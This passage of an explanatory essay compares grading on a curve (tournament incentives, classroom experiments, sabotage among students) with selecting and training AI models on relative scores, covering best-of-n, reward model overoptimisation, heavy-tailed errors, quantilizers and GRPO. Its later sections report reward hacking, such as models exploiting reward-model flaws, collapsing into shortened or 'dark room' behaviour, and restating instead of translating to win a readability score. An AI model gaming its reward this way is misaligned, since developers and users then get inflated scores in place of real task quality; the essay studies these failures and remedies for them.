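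| Luck in each score | Students who are level | Students 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2.8 percentage points | 0.3 percentage points |
| 20 points | 1.4 percentage points | 0.8 percentage points |

If winning is worth $1,000 more than losing and luck typically moves each student's score by 10 points, another point of effort is worth $28 to each of two evenly matched students. It is worth only $3 if they are 30 points apart, because the leader will probably win whatever either of them does. More luck weakens the incentive in a close contest, because effort then has less effect on who wins, but strengthens it in a lopsided one, because an upset becomes more likely.

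In a large class, each student competes against the cutoff instead of a single rival. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, luck in grading has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the top 5 percent get honours. About four-fifths of the students are more than one standard deviation of quality away from the cutoff. A small improvement in their work would raise their chance of honours less than a seventh as much as the same improvement would for a student at the cutoff, and for an average student it would make almost no difference. Training AI on relative scores has a similar limit, since a model learns nothing from a comparison in which all its answers score the same.

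Fixed cutoffs have this problem too. Lazear and Rosen pointed out that trying to beat a fixed standard gives a worker the same kind of incentive as trying to beat a rival. A student who is sure to finish above a 3.9, or sure to miss it, has little reason to work harder for the honour. Only something like a piece rate rewards every improvement equally.

A rank cutoff suits a teacher who doesn't know the class well, because it moves with everyone's scores. Brownback (2014) observes in *A Field Experiment on Effort Allocation under Relative Grading* that such a teacher may set a fixed cutoff so high or so low that hardly anyone tries.

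Employers can offset the effect of luck on effort by widening the gap between the prizes. Lazear and Rosen showed that with the right gap, a tournament produces as much effort as a piece rate, provided the workers are equally able and don't mind risk. University students differ in ability, and a university has little control over what its honours are worth.

Lazear and Rosen also found that workers of every ability would rather compete in the strongest league, because the prizes there are bigger. Some Texas families instead chose high schools with weaker competition, since the prize, a guaranteed university place, was the same at every school.

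### Why coarse grades can help

Some students care about their class rank for its own sake. Dubey and Geanakoplos (2010), in *Grading exams*, concluded that broad grades such as A, B and C often motivate these students better than exact scores do.

For example, suppose a strong student scores 90 with hard work and 70 without it, while a weak student scores 60 with hard work and 40 without it. If the teacher publishes exact scores, the strong student comes first either way and has no reason to work. If the teacher gives an A for 80 or more and a B for anything less, the strong student has to work to stay ahead. A curve that gives the top half an A would remove this incentive, because a 70 would be enough again.

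An earlier version of *Grading Exams* reached both conclusions more generally. When abilities differ, the best scheme gives fewer A's than there are top students, which creates a small elite. When everyone knows everyone's ability, a fixed scale works better than a curve. Awarding summa cum laude to the top 5 percent also creates a small elite, but it uses a curve instead of a fixed scale.

### Do students work harder on a curve?

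Brownback tested how the size of the graded group affects effort among 579 students in an economics course at the University of California, San Diego. In each of five weeks, the students took two short online quizzes. One quiz, chosen at random, was graded in groups of 10 students and the other in groups of 100. The top 70 percent of each group got three points and the rest got one. The quizzes counted for about 13 percent of the course grade.

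A group of 10 may happen to contain many weak students or many strong ones, so luck matters more than in a large group. Students below the 30th percentile should therefore try harder in the small group, where they might get lucky, and the others should try harder in the large one. Group sizes vary far more in Texas. Brownback notes that the state's top 10 percent guarantee covers one high school with 6,015 students and another with nine.

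After correcting for quiz order, Brownback found that students spent an average of about 46 seconds (5 percent) longer on the quiz graded in the large group. Their scores did not differ significantly. Each quiz had only four questions, so a small improvement would have been hard to detect, but the extra time is weak evidence that students learned more.

Only the weakest students, roughly the bottom 2 percent by GPA, clearly spent more time on the small-group quiz. Contrary to the prediction, most of the others below the cutoff spent more time on the large-group quiz. Brownback suggests that they overestimated their rank because they didn't realise that weaker students tend to avoid the course. The 2018 published version, *A classroom experiment on effort allocation under relative grading*, also reports that all but the weakest students put in more effort in larger groups.

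Brownback compared one curve with another, whereas *Does relative grading help male students?* (Czibor, Onderstal and colleagues, 2020) compared a curve with fixed standards at the University of Amsterdam. It found no significant effect on students' preparation or scores. According to a 2014 version of the study, the course had 529 students, each randomly assigned to one of the two grading methods for the midterm. Students graded on the curve answered 19.37 of the 30 questions correctly on average, and the others 19.20. With about 480 students taking the exam, these results make a gain of more than about one question unlikely, but a smaller gain is possible.

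The 2014 version reported that men in the English-language programme did better when graded on a curve. The published version found no significant effect among men or among students who scored as more competitive. A result that appears only in a small subgroup can easily be due to chance, so the null result is more reliable.

Czibor and colleagues think the curve had no effect because many Dutch students only want to pass. In the 2014 version, they cite 148 students who had done well enough by the midterm to pass just by turning up to the final. These students' average fell from 23.4 correct answers to 19.2, while other students' average fell by about one. But students picked for a high score on one exam usually do less well on the next. If the final was about two questions harder and scores on the two exams had a correlation a little below 0.5, both drops would appear even if nobody had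 slacked off.

In *Does the Response to Competition Depend on Perceived Ability?* (2019), Bedard and Fischer provide the clearest evidence that competition can discourage students. They gave 2,415 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, a ten-question economics quiz that didn't count towards their grades. Some students earned 50 cents for each correct answer. Others competed in groups of two, six or ten, where only the winner or the top half earned money, at a higher rate per answer.

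Among students who expected less than an A in their course, those who had to compete scored 16 to 33 percent of a standard deviation lower, or about a third to two-thirds of a question. Competition made no clear difference to students who expected an A. This roughly fits the idea that students far below a cutoff give up. But if that were the reason, weak students should have tried harder when half the group won than when only one person did, and Bedard and Fischer found no sign of that. Stress could also have lowered the scores, though Bedard and Fischer thought this less likely because so little was at stake.

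The drop came mainly from students who expected a lower grade and got one. Students who wrongly expected an A showed no drop, so overconfidence may keep some students trying. When Bedard and Fischer replaced the economics questions with simple arithmetic for a smaller group, competition no longer lowered weak students' scores. Results from simple tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how students respond to competition in their courses.

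Weak students may respond better when the cutoff is nearer to them. Czibor and colleagues cite Paredes's research on a Chilean university that switched some first-year courses to a curve. In Paredes's model, students care only about passing, and the weaker ones work harder on a curve than under a fixed standard. The data supported this, assuming that students in the courses that switched would otherwise have followed the same trend as the rest.

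### Lowering the others

In 1989, Lazear added sabotage to the theory in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*. In a two-person tournament, winning depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Taking one unit away from a rival therefore helps as much as producing one more, and a competitor will do whichever is easier. A bigger prize encourages both effort and sabotage. Where workers can easily sabotage each other, Lazear argued, an employer may do better with smaller differences in pay. *Sabotage in Tournaments*, a laboratory study, confirmed that effort and sabotage both rise with the gap between the prizes.

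Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, studied a subtler kind of sabotage, in which people misreport how well their rivals have done. According to a 2007 version of the paper, 160 students in groups of eight spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated their quality. A postal worker with no stake in the result did the same, which let the researchers check the students' reports.

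Under the piece rate, students earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality. In the tournaments, the best of the eight also got a $25 bonus. In one tournament the supervisor alone judged the work, and in the other the students' reports about each other counted too.

| Average per student | Envelopes made | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
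|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Tournament, supervisor judges | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| Tournament, students' reports count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The bonus increased output when only the supervisor judged, though the difference was barely significant. Once rivals' reports counted, students produced less than under the piece rate. They also gave each other credit for about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. Nine reports put a rival's output at zero. The most productive students suffered most, since someone who made four more envelopes than a rival could expect that rival to report a lead of only about three.

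Carpenter and colleagues argue that output fell because students expected unfair reports and saw less point in working. Only 60 percent of those whose reports counted had expected an accurate count, compared with 88 percent of all participants. After adjusting for this expectation, the researchers no longer found a fall in output. Their explanation is less certain than the fall itself, because they measured the expectation with a single question at the end of the session, when students already knew how they had treated their rivals.

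### Would students do this to each other?

University students rarely mark their rivals' work, so they usually can't sabotage each other by marking harshly. In the envelope experiment, students rated their rivals slightly low even when the ratings didn't count, but the supervisor's judgement kept this from affecting anyone's pay. At Amsterdam a machine marked the exams, so nobody could lower a classmate's mark this way. Impartial marking protects well against this kind of sabotage, but it can't stop a student from withholding notes or giving a classmate a wrong answer.

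The evidence that students would withhold help is limited. Most experiments look only at effort, including the related laboratory contests in Andreoni and Brownback (2014). Burleigh and Meegan (2017) addressed the question more directly by asking people whether they would share their notes from an important lecture. When grading was on a curve, people were less willing to share with someone whose standing was close to their own or unknown to them. But the situations were imagined, and refusing to help is milder than sabotage.

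Evidence from outside universities is similar. Carpenter and colleagues cite a survey of Australian manufacturing by Drago and Garvey, in which workers helped each other less when promotion brought bigger rewards. They also cite Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, who found that football teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both attacking and dirty play, but scored no more goals overall. None of this shows that students graded on a curve actively sabotage each other. Critics of Harvard's cap who feared sabotage went well beyond the evidence, but their worry that students would help each other less is reasonable.

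Group size is probably the main limit on sabotage, since a student in a large class gains little by hurting one rival. At Amsterdam, students did homework in teams with people graded on the same curve, and the curve had no significant effect on how they prepared. With more than 200 others on the curve, helping a few teammates hardly hurt a student's own grade.

Friendship and conscience should also limit sabotage, since classmates usually spend years together, though the evidence for this is indirect. In the envelope experiment, students who expected others to report honestly undercounted their rivals less, even after Carpenter and colleagues controlled for how many of the others each student knew. *Sabotage in Tournaments* found that people did less damage when the instructions openly called it "sabotage".

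Students can also cooperate against a curve. Czibor and colleagues mention a class that used social media to organise a successful boycott of curved grading. If everyone does equally little, nobody falls behind, but anyone who breaks the agreement can easily come first. Czibor and colleagues thought such an agreement was nearly impossible in their own course, which had over 500 students.

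## Picking the highest-scored of many AI answers

A developer can give a language model the same question 20 times, score the 20 answers and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This is the closest AI counterpart of a top 5 percent cutoff. Students who learn that a course has a curve can work harder, drop the course or stop sharing their notes, but the AI's answers can't respond to being ranked. The model stays the same and no answer affects another, so anything that goes wrong comes from the selection itself.

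### Where the scores come from

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, some better than others.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often check answers automatically. For most other requests they use a reward model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the better answer of each pair a higher score. Its training usually assumes that

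probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred, and an answer that leads by 2 points has about an 88 percent chance. Only differences between scores matter, so a score has no meaning without other answers to compare it with.

### The best of 20

Choosing the highest-scored of *n* answers is called best-of-n. To see how selective it is, imagine ranking every answer the model might give to a prompt, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. All *n* answers fall below a point *u* with probability *u*ⁿ, which puts the best of them, on average, at

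*n*/(*n* + 1).

The highest-scored of 20 answers falls, on average, at about the 95th percentile of the model's own answers. About 36 percent of the time, none of the 20 is in the top 5 percent. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a little below the average of 2.06 for the whole top 5 percent.

Researchers measure how far a method moves a model from its original behaviour by its KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). They divide each answer's new probability by its old one, take the natural logarithm, and average the result over the answers the new method gives. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an answer at point *u* by *nu*ⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of this gives

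KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

For 20 answers, the result is about 2.05 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. This is an upper limit, since the shift is smaller if the model often repeats the same answer. KL grows slowly with more answers, and it takes 60,000 of them to reach 10 nats.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Turning them into percentiles, doubling them or taking their logarithms leaves the same answer on top. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could therefore rescale its reward models after the experiments without affecting the best-of-n results.

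Training that uses the size of the score is different. Suppose a model could learn either of two habits. The first always gives an answer that scores 2 and beats 90 percent of the original model's answers. The second gives a median answer, which scores 0, nine times out of ten. The tenth time, it gives an answer with the top score of 30. Training on scores would favour the second habit because its average score is higher, 3 against 2. Training on percentiles would favour the first because its average percentile is 90, against 55 for the second.

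### More selection, lower quality

To find out when selection stops helping, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers, and asking people to judge enough of them is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a paper by three OpenAI researchers, instead treated the scores of a large "gold" reward model as the true quality. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these labels to train smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers by the proxy's score and checked how the gold model scored them.

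As they selected from more answers, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, the researchers fitted the curve

gain in gold score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √KL.

In the formula, *α* describes how much selection helps at the start, and *β* describes how quickly the benefit wears off. The gain peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is gone at twice that distance, which means four times the KL. With best-of-n, if the peak came at 4 nats, or about 150 answers, the gain would disappear only at 16 nats, or about 24 million answers. The researchers chose the formula using at most 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still fit the results when they went on to 60,000.

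Larger proxy models had a smaller *β*, and more training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. Making the model that wrote the answers five times larger hardly changed the KL at which the gold score peaked.

In the earlier arithmetic on the top 5 percent, independent bell-curve errors never made stricter selection harmful, so the falling gold score means that the proxies' errors were of another kind. The researchers mainly blamed extremal Goodhart, in which strong selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They also pointed out that the gold model is only a substitute for people's judgment. Their curves measure how far one reward model departs from another, and don't include any flaws in the gold model.

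More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, showed that with *M* comparisons and a KL of *K*, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

A set of *M* comparisons involves at most 2*M* answers, and the best of 2*M* draws from a bell curve isn't very far above the mean, even when *M* is huge. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, selecting harder adds nothing and risks overoptimisation. By this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

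Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln *M* explained 99.2 percent of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in *M* explained 57.1 percent. A plain logarithm explained 99.0 percent, so the results support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula.

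### Retraining the reward model

Developers usually also train the model to earn higher scores, which is called reinforcement learning. This can move a model hundreds of nats from where it started, much further than best-of-n can, so overoptimisation matters more.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons on the trained model's answers, retrain the reward model and start again. The scaling laws of 2022 predicted that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds would add *βd* ln *k* to the gold score. Each extra round would add less than the one before, and going from three rounds to four would add about 40 percent as much as going from one to two.

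Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with a small language model and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence, though most methods gained little after the third round and some overoptimisation remained.

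Wolf and colleagues got the best results by pooling the comparisons from every round and restarting from the original model each time. When they continued from the latest model instead, it didn't recover from early overoptimisation, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Evidently, a better reward model can't always undo what a model learned from a worse one.

### Bounding the reward

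Another remedy is to stop rewarding extreme scores. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtracted the score of a reference answer, written by the model as it was before this training, and put the difference through the same S-shaped formula that turns score differences into preferences:

reward = 1/(1 + e^−(score − reference score)).

With several reference answers, they averaged the results, so the reward is roughly the share of reference answers that the new one would beat, according to the reward model. This is close to a percentile rank, and like Harvard's average percentile rank, it gives little extra credit for a very large lead. Increasing a lead from 5 points to 10 adds 5 to the raw score but less than 0.01 to the reward.

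Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on several versions of the reward. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model. The win rates below are adjusted for length because AI judges tend to favour long answers.

| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model | Average length, starting model = 1 |
|---|---|---|
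| Raw score | 0.1 percent | 2.2 |
| Standard deviations above a running average | 0.03 percent | 3.5 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around a running average | 0 percent | 3.4 |
| Score rescaled between the lowest and highest so far | 67.0 percent | 1.3 |
| Approximate share of reference answers beaten | 70.8 percent | 1.3 |

An untrained copy would win 50 percent of the time, so training on raw scores made the model much worse. Clipping the scores also failed, so a bound alone was not enough, perhaps because the limits were set around a running average that rose with the model's scores.

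Bounding the rewards may help more by stabilizing training than by improving judgments of quality. The main experiments used a method that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the rewards, and Fu and colleagues found that very large rewards make this difficult. Bounding helped less with GRPO, a method without a critic.

### Allowing for errors in the scores

A developer can also assume that the reward model is wrong within certain limits. Standard robust optimisation looks for the model that does best under the worst plausible errors. This can be too cautious, because it guards against errors that would also hurt every alternative. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) instead minimised regret, the gap between the chosen model and the best one under the same errors.

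In theory, the solution spreads probability over several high-scoring answers instead of putting it all on the top one. It spreads probability more widely when it allows for larger errors. In practice, the method gives a bonus to high-scoring answers that the model still rarely produces.

With a language model of 0.5 billion parameters, the new method's peak gain in gold score was 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO, 1.20 for PPO, the standard method with a critic, and 0.79 for standard robust optimisation. Even at that peak, the proxy score overstated the new method's gain by 1.10. The researchers could identify each method's peak because they had a gold model. A developer with only the proxy would have to guess when to stop.

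### Thin tails and heavy tails

Rare but very large errors can spoil a strict selection, as the leaked exam answers did in the earlier example. How common such errors are depends on the tails of their distribution. Height has thin tails, so if two people's combined height is exceptional, both are probably tall. Wealth has heavy tails, so if their combined wealth is exceptional, one of them probably has most of it. A reward model's score is also a sum, made up of quality and error. If the errors have much heavier tails than quality does, an exceptionally high score is nearly all error.

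Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, when scoring errors are independent of quality, the effect of selecting high-scoring answers depends on the tails of the errors and of quality. If the errors have a thin enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of answers scoring above a threshold rises without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors have a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, that average falls back to the average of all answers.

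Suppose best-of-n is used to pick among answers whose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One reward model makes bell-curve errors with a variance of 0.25 on every answer. Another scores 999 answers in 1,000 exactly right, but adds a huge amount to the score of the thousandth, whatever its quality. These rare errors differ so much in size that, among the answers that have them, the one with the largest error always scores highest.

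| Answers to choose from | Quality of the winner, small errors on every answer | Quality of the winner, rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.67 | 1.83 |
| 100 | 2.24 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.90 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.44 | 0.00 |

The second reward model looks slightly better with up to 100 answers, but with 10,000, its highest-scored answer is no better than a random one. A developer who tested both models on small samples would probably choose the wrong one.

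Limiting the KL doesn't prevent this kind of failure in training. Kwa and colleagues showed that if the scores are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score while its KL stays arbitrarily close to zero. It does this by answering normally almost all the time and very occasionally giving an answer with an enormous score.

Reward models may not have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 chatbot answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings that would earn extreme scores. The best one they found was so improbable that a model giving it 1 percent of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from its original behaviour, while its average score would have risen by less than 0.03. These results are reassuring for ordinary use, but 16,000 answers would probably not reveal an error that occurs once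 in 100,000. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice, so thin tails alone don't guarantee good results.

Bounding the reward rules out the failure that heavy-tailed reward errors cause in training, but it doesn't help with best-of-n, which picks the highest-scored of n answers. Bounding the scores doesn't change their order, so an absurdly overrated answer still comes first.

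### Choosing at random from the top

A safer way to select is to accept a high score instead of insisting on the highest. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives Taylor's example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, draws possible actions from a base distribution, such as the answers a model would ordinarily give, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top share *q*.

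A quantilizer with *q* = 5 percent picks at random from the top 5 percent of answers. In the example with rare huge errors, a developer could draw 10,000 answers and have the quantilizer pick from the 500 with the highest scores. About ten of the 500 would be there by mistake, so it would pick one of those only 2 percent of the time. Average quality would be about 2.03, compared with zero for always taking the top answer. When the scores are good, however, the quantilizer gives up most of the benefit of drawing so many answers.

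Its guarantee follows from a short calculation. Picking from the top *q* makes an answer at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm under the base distribution.

At *q* = 5 percent, the factor is 20. If the original model gives a seriously harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, the quantilizer does so at most once in 500, even if every harmful answer gets a top score. A system that always picked the highest-scored answer might give a harmful one every time.

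The best of 20 has the same limit, because an answer can win only if it is among the 20 drawn, and the chance of that is at most 20 times its original probability. The quantilizer's answers average the 97.5th percentile, compared with the 95th for the best of 20, but its KL divergence is also higher, at 3.00 nats instead of 2.05. The two methods differ more in what happens when they draw more answers. The guarantee weakens under best-of-n, while a quantilizer with a fixed *q* keeps the same limit.

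The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If ordinary answers already do some harm, 20 times as much may be unacceptable, and even a very small probability of catastrophe may be too high once multiplied by 20. The guarantee also limits only harm, so if the proxy is useless, the top 5 percent are no better than the rest.

The 20-fold limit on how much more likely an answer can become applies only to a single choice. If an AI agent picks from the top 5 percent separately at each of ten steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, times as likely, which is too large to be a useful limit. The agent would have to rank whole plans instead of single steps to keep the factor at 20.

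Finally, the base distribution has to stay the same. A university can't rely on this, because students change their courses and schools in response to the cutoff. Selecting among an AI model's answers doesn't change the model, but developers can also train it on the winners, a method Lambert covers as rejection sampling. The winners then become the model's ordinary answers, and the next round selects from those. After two rounds at 5 percent, the limit is 400 times the original harm, so a harmful answer that started at a rate of one in 10,000 could reach one in 25.

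## Training AI on scores relative to other answers

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring answer without changing the model. Training can also use the lower-scoring answers, by making the model less likely to write similar ones. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) does this, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes it and its variants as a standard part of training language models after they first learn from text. GRPO scores each answer against others to the same prompt, much as a teacher grades on a curve. Grading on a curve puts students in competition with each other, but it is less obvious that GRPO does this to answers.

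### From a group of answers to an update

GRPO repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a group of answers, often eight.
2. A program, an AI judge or a reward model gives each answer a reward. A program that checks mathematics might give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training software subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward.
4. In the standard version, it also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
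5. It then adjusts the model so that answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the result.

The number that comes out of step 4 is the answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

This is a standardised score, like the z-scores Harvard considered for honours, rather than a rank, so an answer with a bigger lead can get a bigger advantage. Two groups of four answers illustrate the formula.

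| Group | Rewards | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three wrong answers and a right one | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.433 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |
| Four wrong answers with tiny style bonuses | 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.007 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |

In the second group, no answer is correct and the rewards differ by at most 0.02. Yet training pushes the model towards the best-styled wrong answer almost as strongly as it pushed the model towards the right answer in the first group. Making the bonuses a hundred times smaller would barely change the advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink too. Without any bonuses, all four advantages would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

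Rewards of 0 and 1 mostly avoid this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates that in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling from dividing by it differs between groups by a factor of at most 1.51. In the paper's experiments, language models were trained to recommend items, and one version of the reward was the share of people who had named an item. If 40 people had responded and only one answer in the group matched anything they named, that answer could get the same advantage whether it matched one person's choice or everyone's. The paper describes this as a worst case, and one of its models trained on such rewards without trouble.

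### How a small bonus can ruin training

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) studied AI agents that carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. The agents earned a reward of 10 for success and nothing for failure. Because early successes are rare, Wang added a small bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next, which should have given the agents something to learn from before they succeeded.

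In the household tasks, every run that kept this bonus and the usual division collapsed, with agents that predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. The title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprises doesn't simply sit in a dark room, which is close to what these agents ended up doing.

Wang explains the collapse with one line of algebra. Suppose every attempt in a group fails, so the attempts differ only in their prediction scores *s*, which the developer multiplies by a small number *λ* to get the bonus. The advantage is then

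(*λs* − *λ* × mean of *s*) / (*λ* × standard deviation of *s*),

and *λ* cancels. This assumes that the bonus accounts for most of the differences in the group. Wang tried values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the final success rate was at most 1 percent with all three. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents trained without the bonus.

The advantages in these runs reached about 7 to 9, although no advantage in a group of four can exceed 1.73. The software had pooled the steps from all four attempts, up to 200 in total, and compared each step with all the others. In a pool that large, an advantage can reach about 14. The size of the comparison group therefore matters here too, even when the developer sets it by accident.

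Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same kind of collapse on school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1 point, and every answer lost up to 0.3 points for length, so even a long right answer earned far more than a short wrong one. But when all the answers to a question were wrong, the shortest earned the highest reward, and the division turned its small lead into a full-sized advantage. The model learned to write less, until its answers were often too short to contain any working.

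### Dropping the division or the groups

Developers have two simple repairs for this, Dr. GRPO and DAPO. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares them with GRPO by how each uses the standard deviation of a group's scores. GRPO divides by it, while Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") only subtracts the mean. DAPO drops groups in which the standard deviation is zero because the answers are all right or all wrong.

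Yu tried both repairs with a model that could already solve about 71.5 percent of the problems. The table shows how many it solved after 40 rounds of training.

| Groups used for training | With division | Without division |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 8.0 percent | 71.8 percent |
| Groups whose total rewards differ | 4.0 percent | 74.7 percent |
| Groups with both right and wrong answers | 75.4 percent | 73.8 percent |

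The second row shows how filtering can fail. As published, DAPO checks whether the answers in a group differ in correctness, but a common software package lets developers check whether they differ in total reward instead. Once the reward includes a length penalty, the totals differ in nearly every group of wrong answers, so those groups pass the filter. In a test with the package's own DAPO software, Yu changed only this setting, and the final result fell from 76.3 to 16.0 percent without any warning.

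The figures with the division are averages of four runs each, but those without it come from single runs, so the small differences among the successful versions mean little. A larger model on harder problems showed the same pattern, scoring zero with the division and no filter, and 67.5 percent without the division. Rewarding longer wrong answers, which encourages padding but leaves the working in place, caused no collapse in 40 rounds.

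The danger is greatest when a task is hard for the model. Yu's larger model already solved 91.3 percent of the school problems, and at most one group in 32 had only wrong answers, so there was little to amplify. But developers usually add bonuses on hard tasks, where a model fails too often to learn from right and wrong alone.

Neither repair fully solves the problem. Without the division, a bonus still pushes the model when every answer in a group is wrong, though by Yu's calculation the push is about a sixth as strong as in a group with both right and wrong answers. Filtering requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. That check can be imperfect, since Yu's filter still worked when 15 percent of the right-or-wrong labels were flipped, but it may not be possible for a poem or a travel plan. In Wang's household tasks, skipping the groups where every attempt failed only partly fixed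 training.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The division also changes how much the model learns from different questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the paper that proposed Dr. GRPO, calls this a difficulty bias. In a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one or seven are right, and 0.5 if four are. Dividing by it scales up the weight of a group with one or seven right answers about 1.5 times as much as that of a group with four. Questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right therefore count for more, relative to other questions, than they would without the division.

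The paper found a second bias, which arises because GRPO divides each answer's update by the answer's length. Shorter right answers get a stronger push per word, and longer wrong answers get a weaker penalty per word, so a model can reduce the penalty by writing more. Some of the growth in the length of AI reasoning during training may come from this bias rather than from better thinking.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, describe a different problem that remains even without the division. Suppose a model gets a question right 10 percent of the time and writes eight answers. The model learns nothing from groups that are all wrong or all right. In the other groups, an average of 17.6 percent of answers are right, so the group mean is about 8 percentage points too high and the advantages are too low. For a question the model gets right 90 percent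 of the time, the group mean is too low and the advantages are too high. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model gets too little credit for solving hard questions and too little penalty for failing easy ones.

Yang and colleagues' theorem covers only the mixed groups. They acknowledge that when the all-wrong groups are counted too, the average returns to 10 percent and the error disappears. It is therefore less clear that training as a whole moves in the wrong direction. Their correction, which gives more weight to questions that have been hard for the model so far, improved results on five sets of mathematics problems, but that could be because extra practice on hard questions helps whether or not the original weights were biased.

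### One inflated score changes the rest

A student who cheats on a curved exam can lower everyone else's grade. Similarly, an answer that exploits a flaw in the reward model can lower the advantages of the honest answers in its GRPO group. Suppose three honest answers have rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their advantages are −1.22, 0 and 1.22, so the model learns to write more like the third. If a fourth answer exploits the flaw and scores 5, the honest answers' advantages become −0.63, −0.58 and −0.53, and the fourth gets 1.73. The model then learns to write more like the fourth and less like all three honest answers, including the best one.

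Discovering the flaw afterwards only partly helps. If the developer sets the fourth answer's advantage to zero, the other three advantages stay negative because the inflated score has already raised the mean. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores each answer in two ways and gives it less weight when the first score is suspiciously higher than the second. It applies these weights before calculating the group's average and spread, so a doubtful answer has little influence on the rest. If the whole group looks doubtful, the entire update shrinks.

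In one experiment, a model learned medical reasoning from an AI judge with a marking scheme, and a second judge without the scheme served as a check. A third judge, not used in training, rated the answers 0.32 with the new method, up from 0.27. The training score still exceeded the third judge's score by 0.23, down from 0.29. The method needs two assessments of every answer and can't find an error that both share. Tian and colleagues prove that no test based on the difference between the two scores can detect a trick that raises both equally.

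### When an easy reward crowds out a hard one

Developers often reward a model for several things at once, such as accuracy and brevity, and add the rewards together. GRPO then gives the most weight to whichever reward varies most within a group. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more, and in one output a model scored 0.99 for readability by restating the English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it.

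Ichihara and colleagues standardised each reward separately before adding them, so that neither could dominate just by varying more. A judge preferred the resulting model's translations to the untrained model's 68.8 percent of the time, compared with 35.6 percent for ordinary GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave 42.6 percent, which was still worse than no training.

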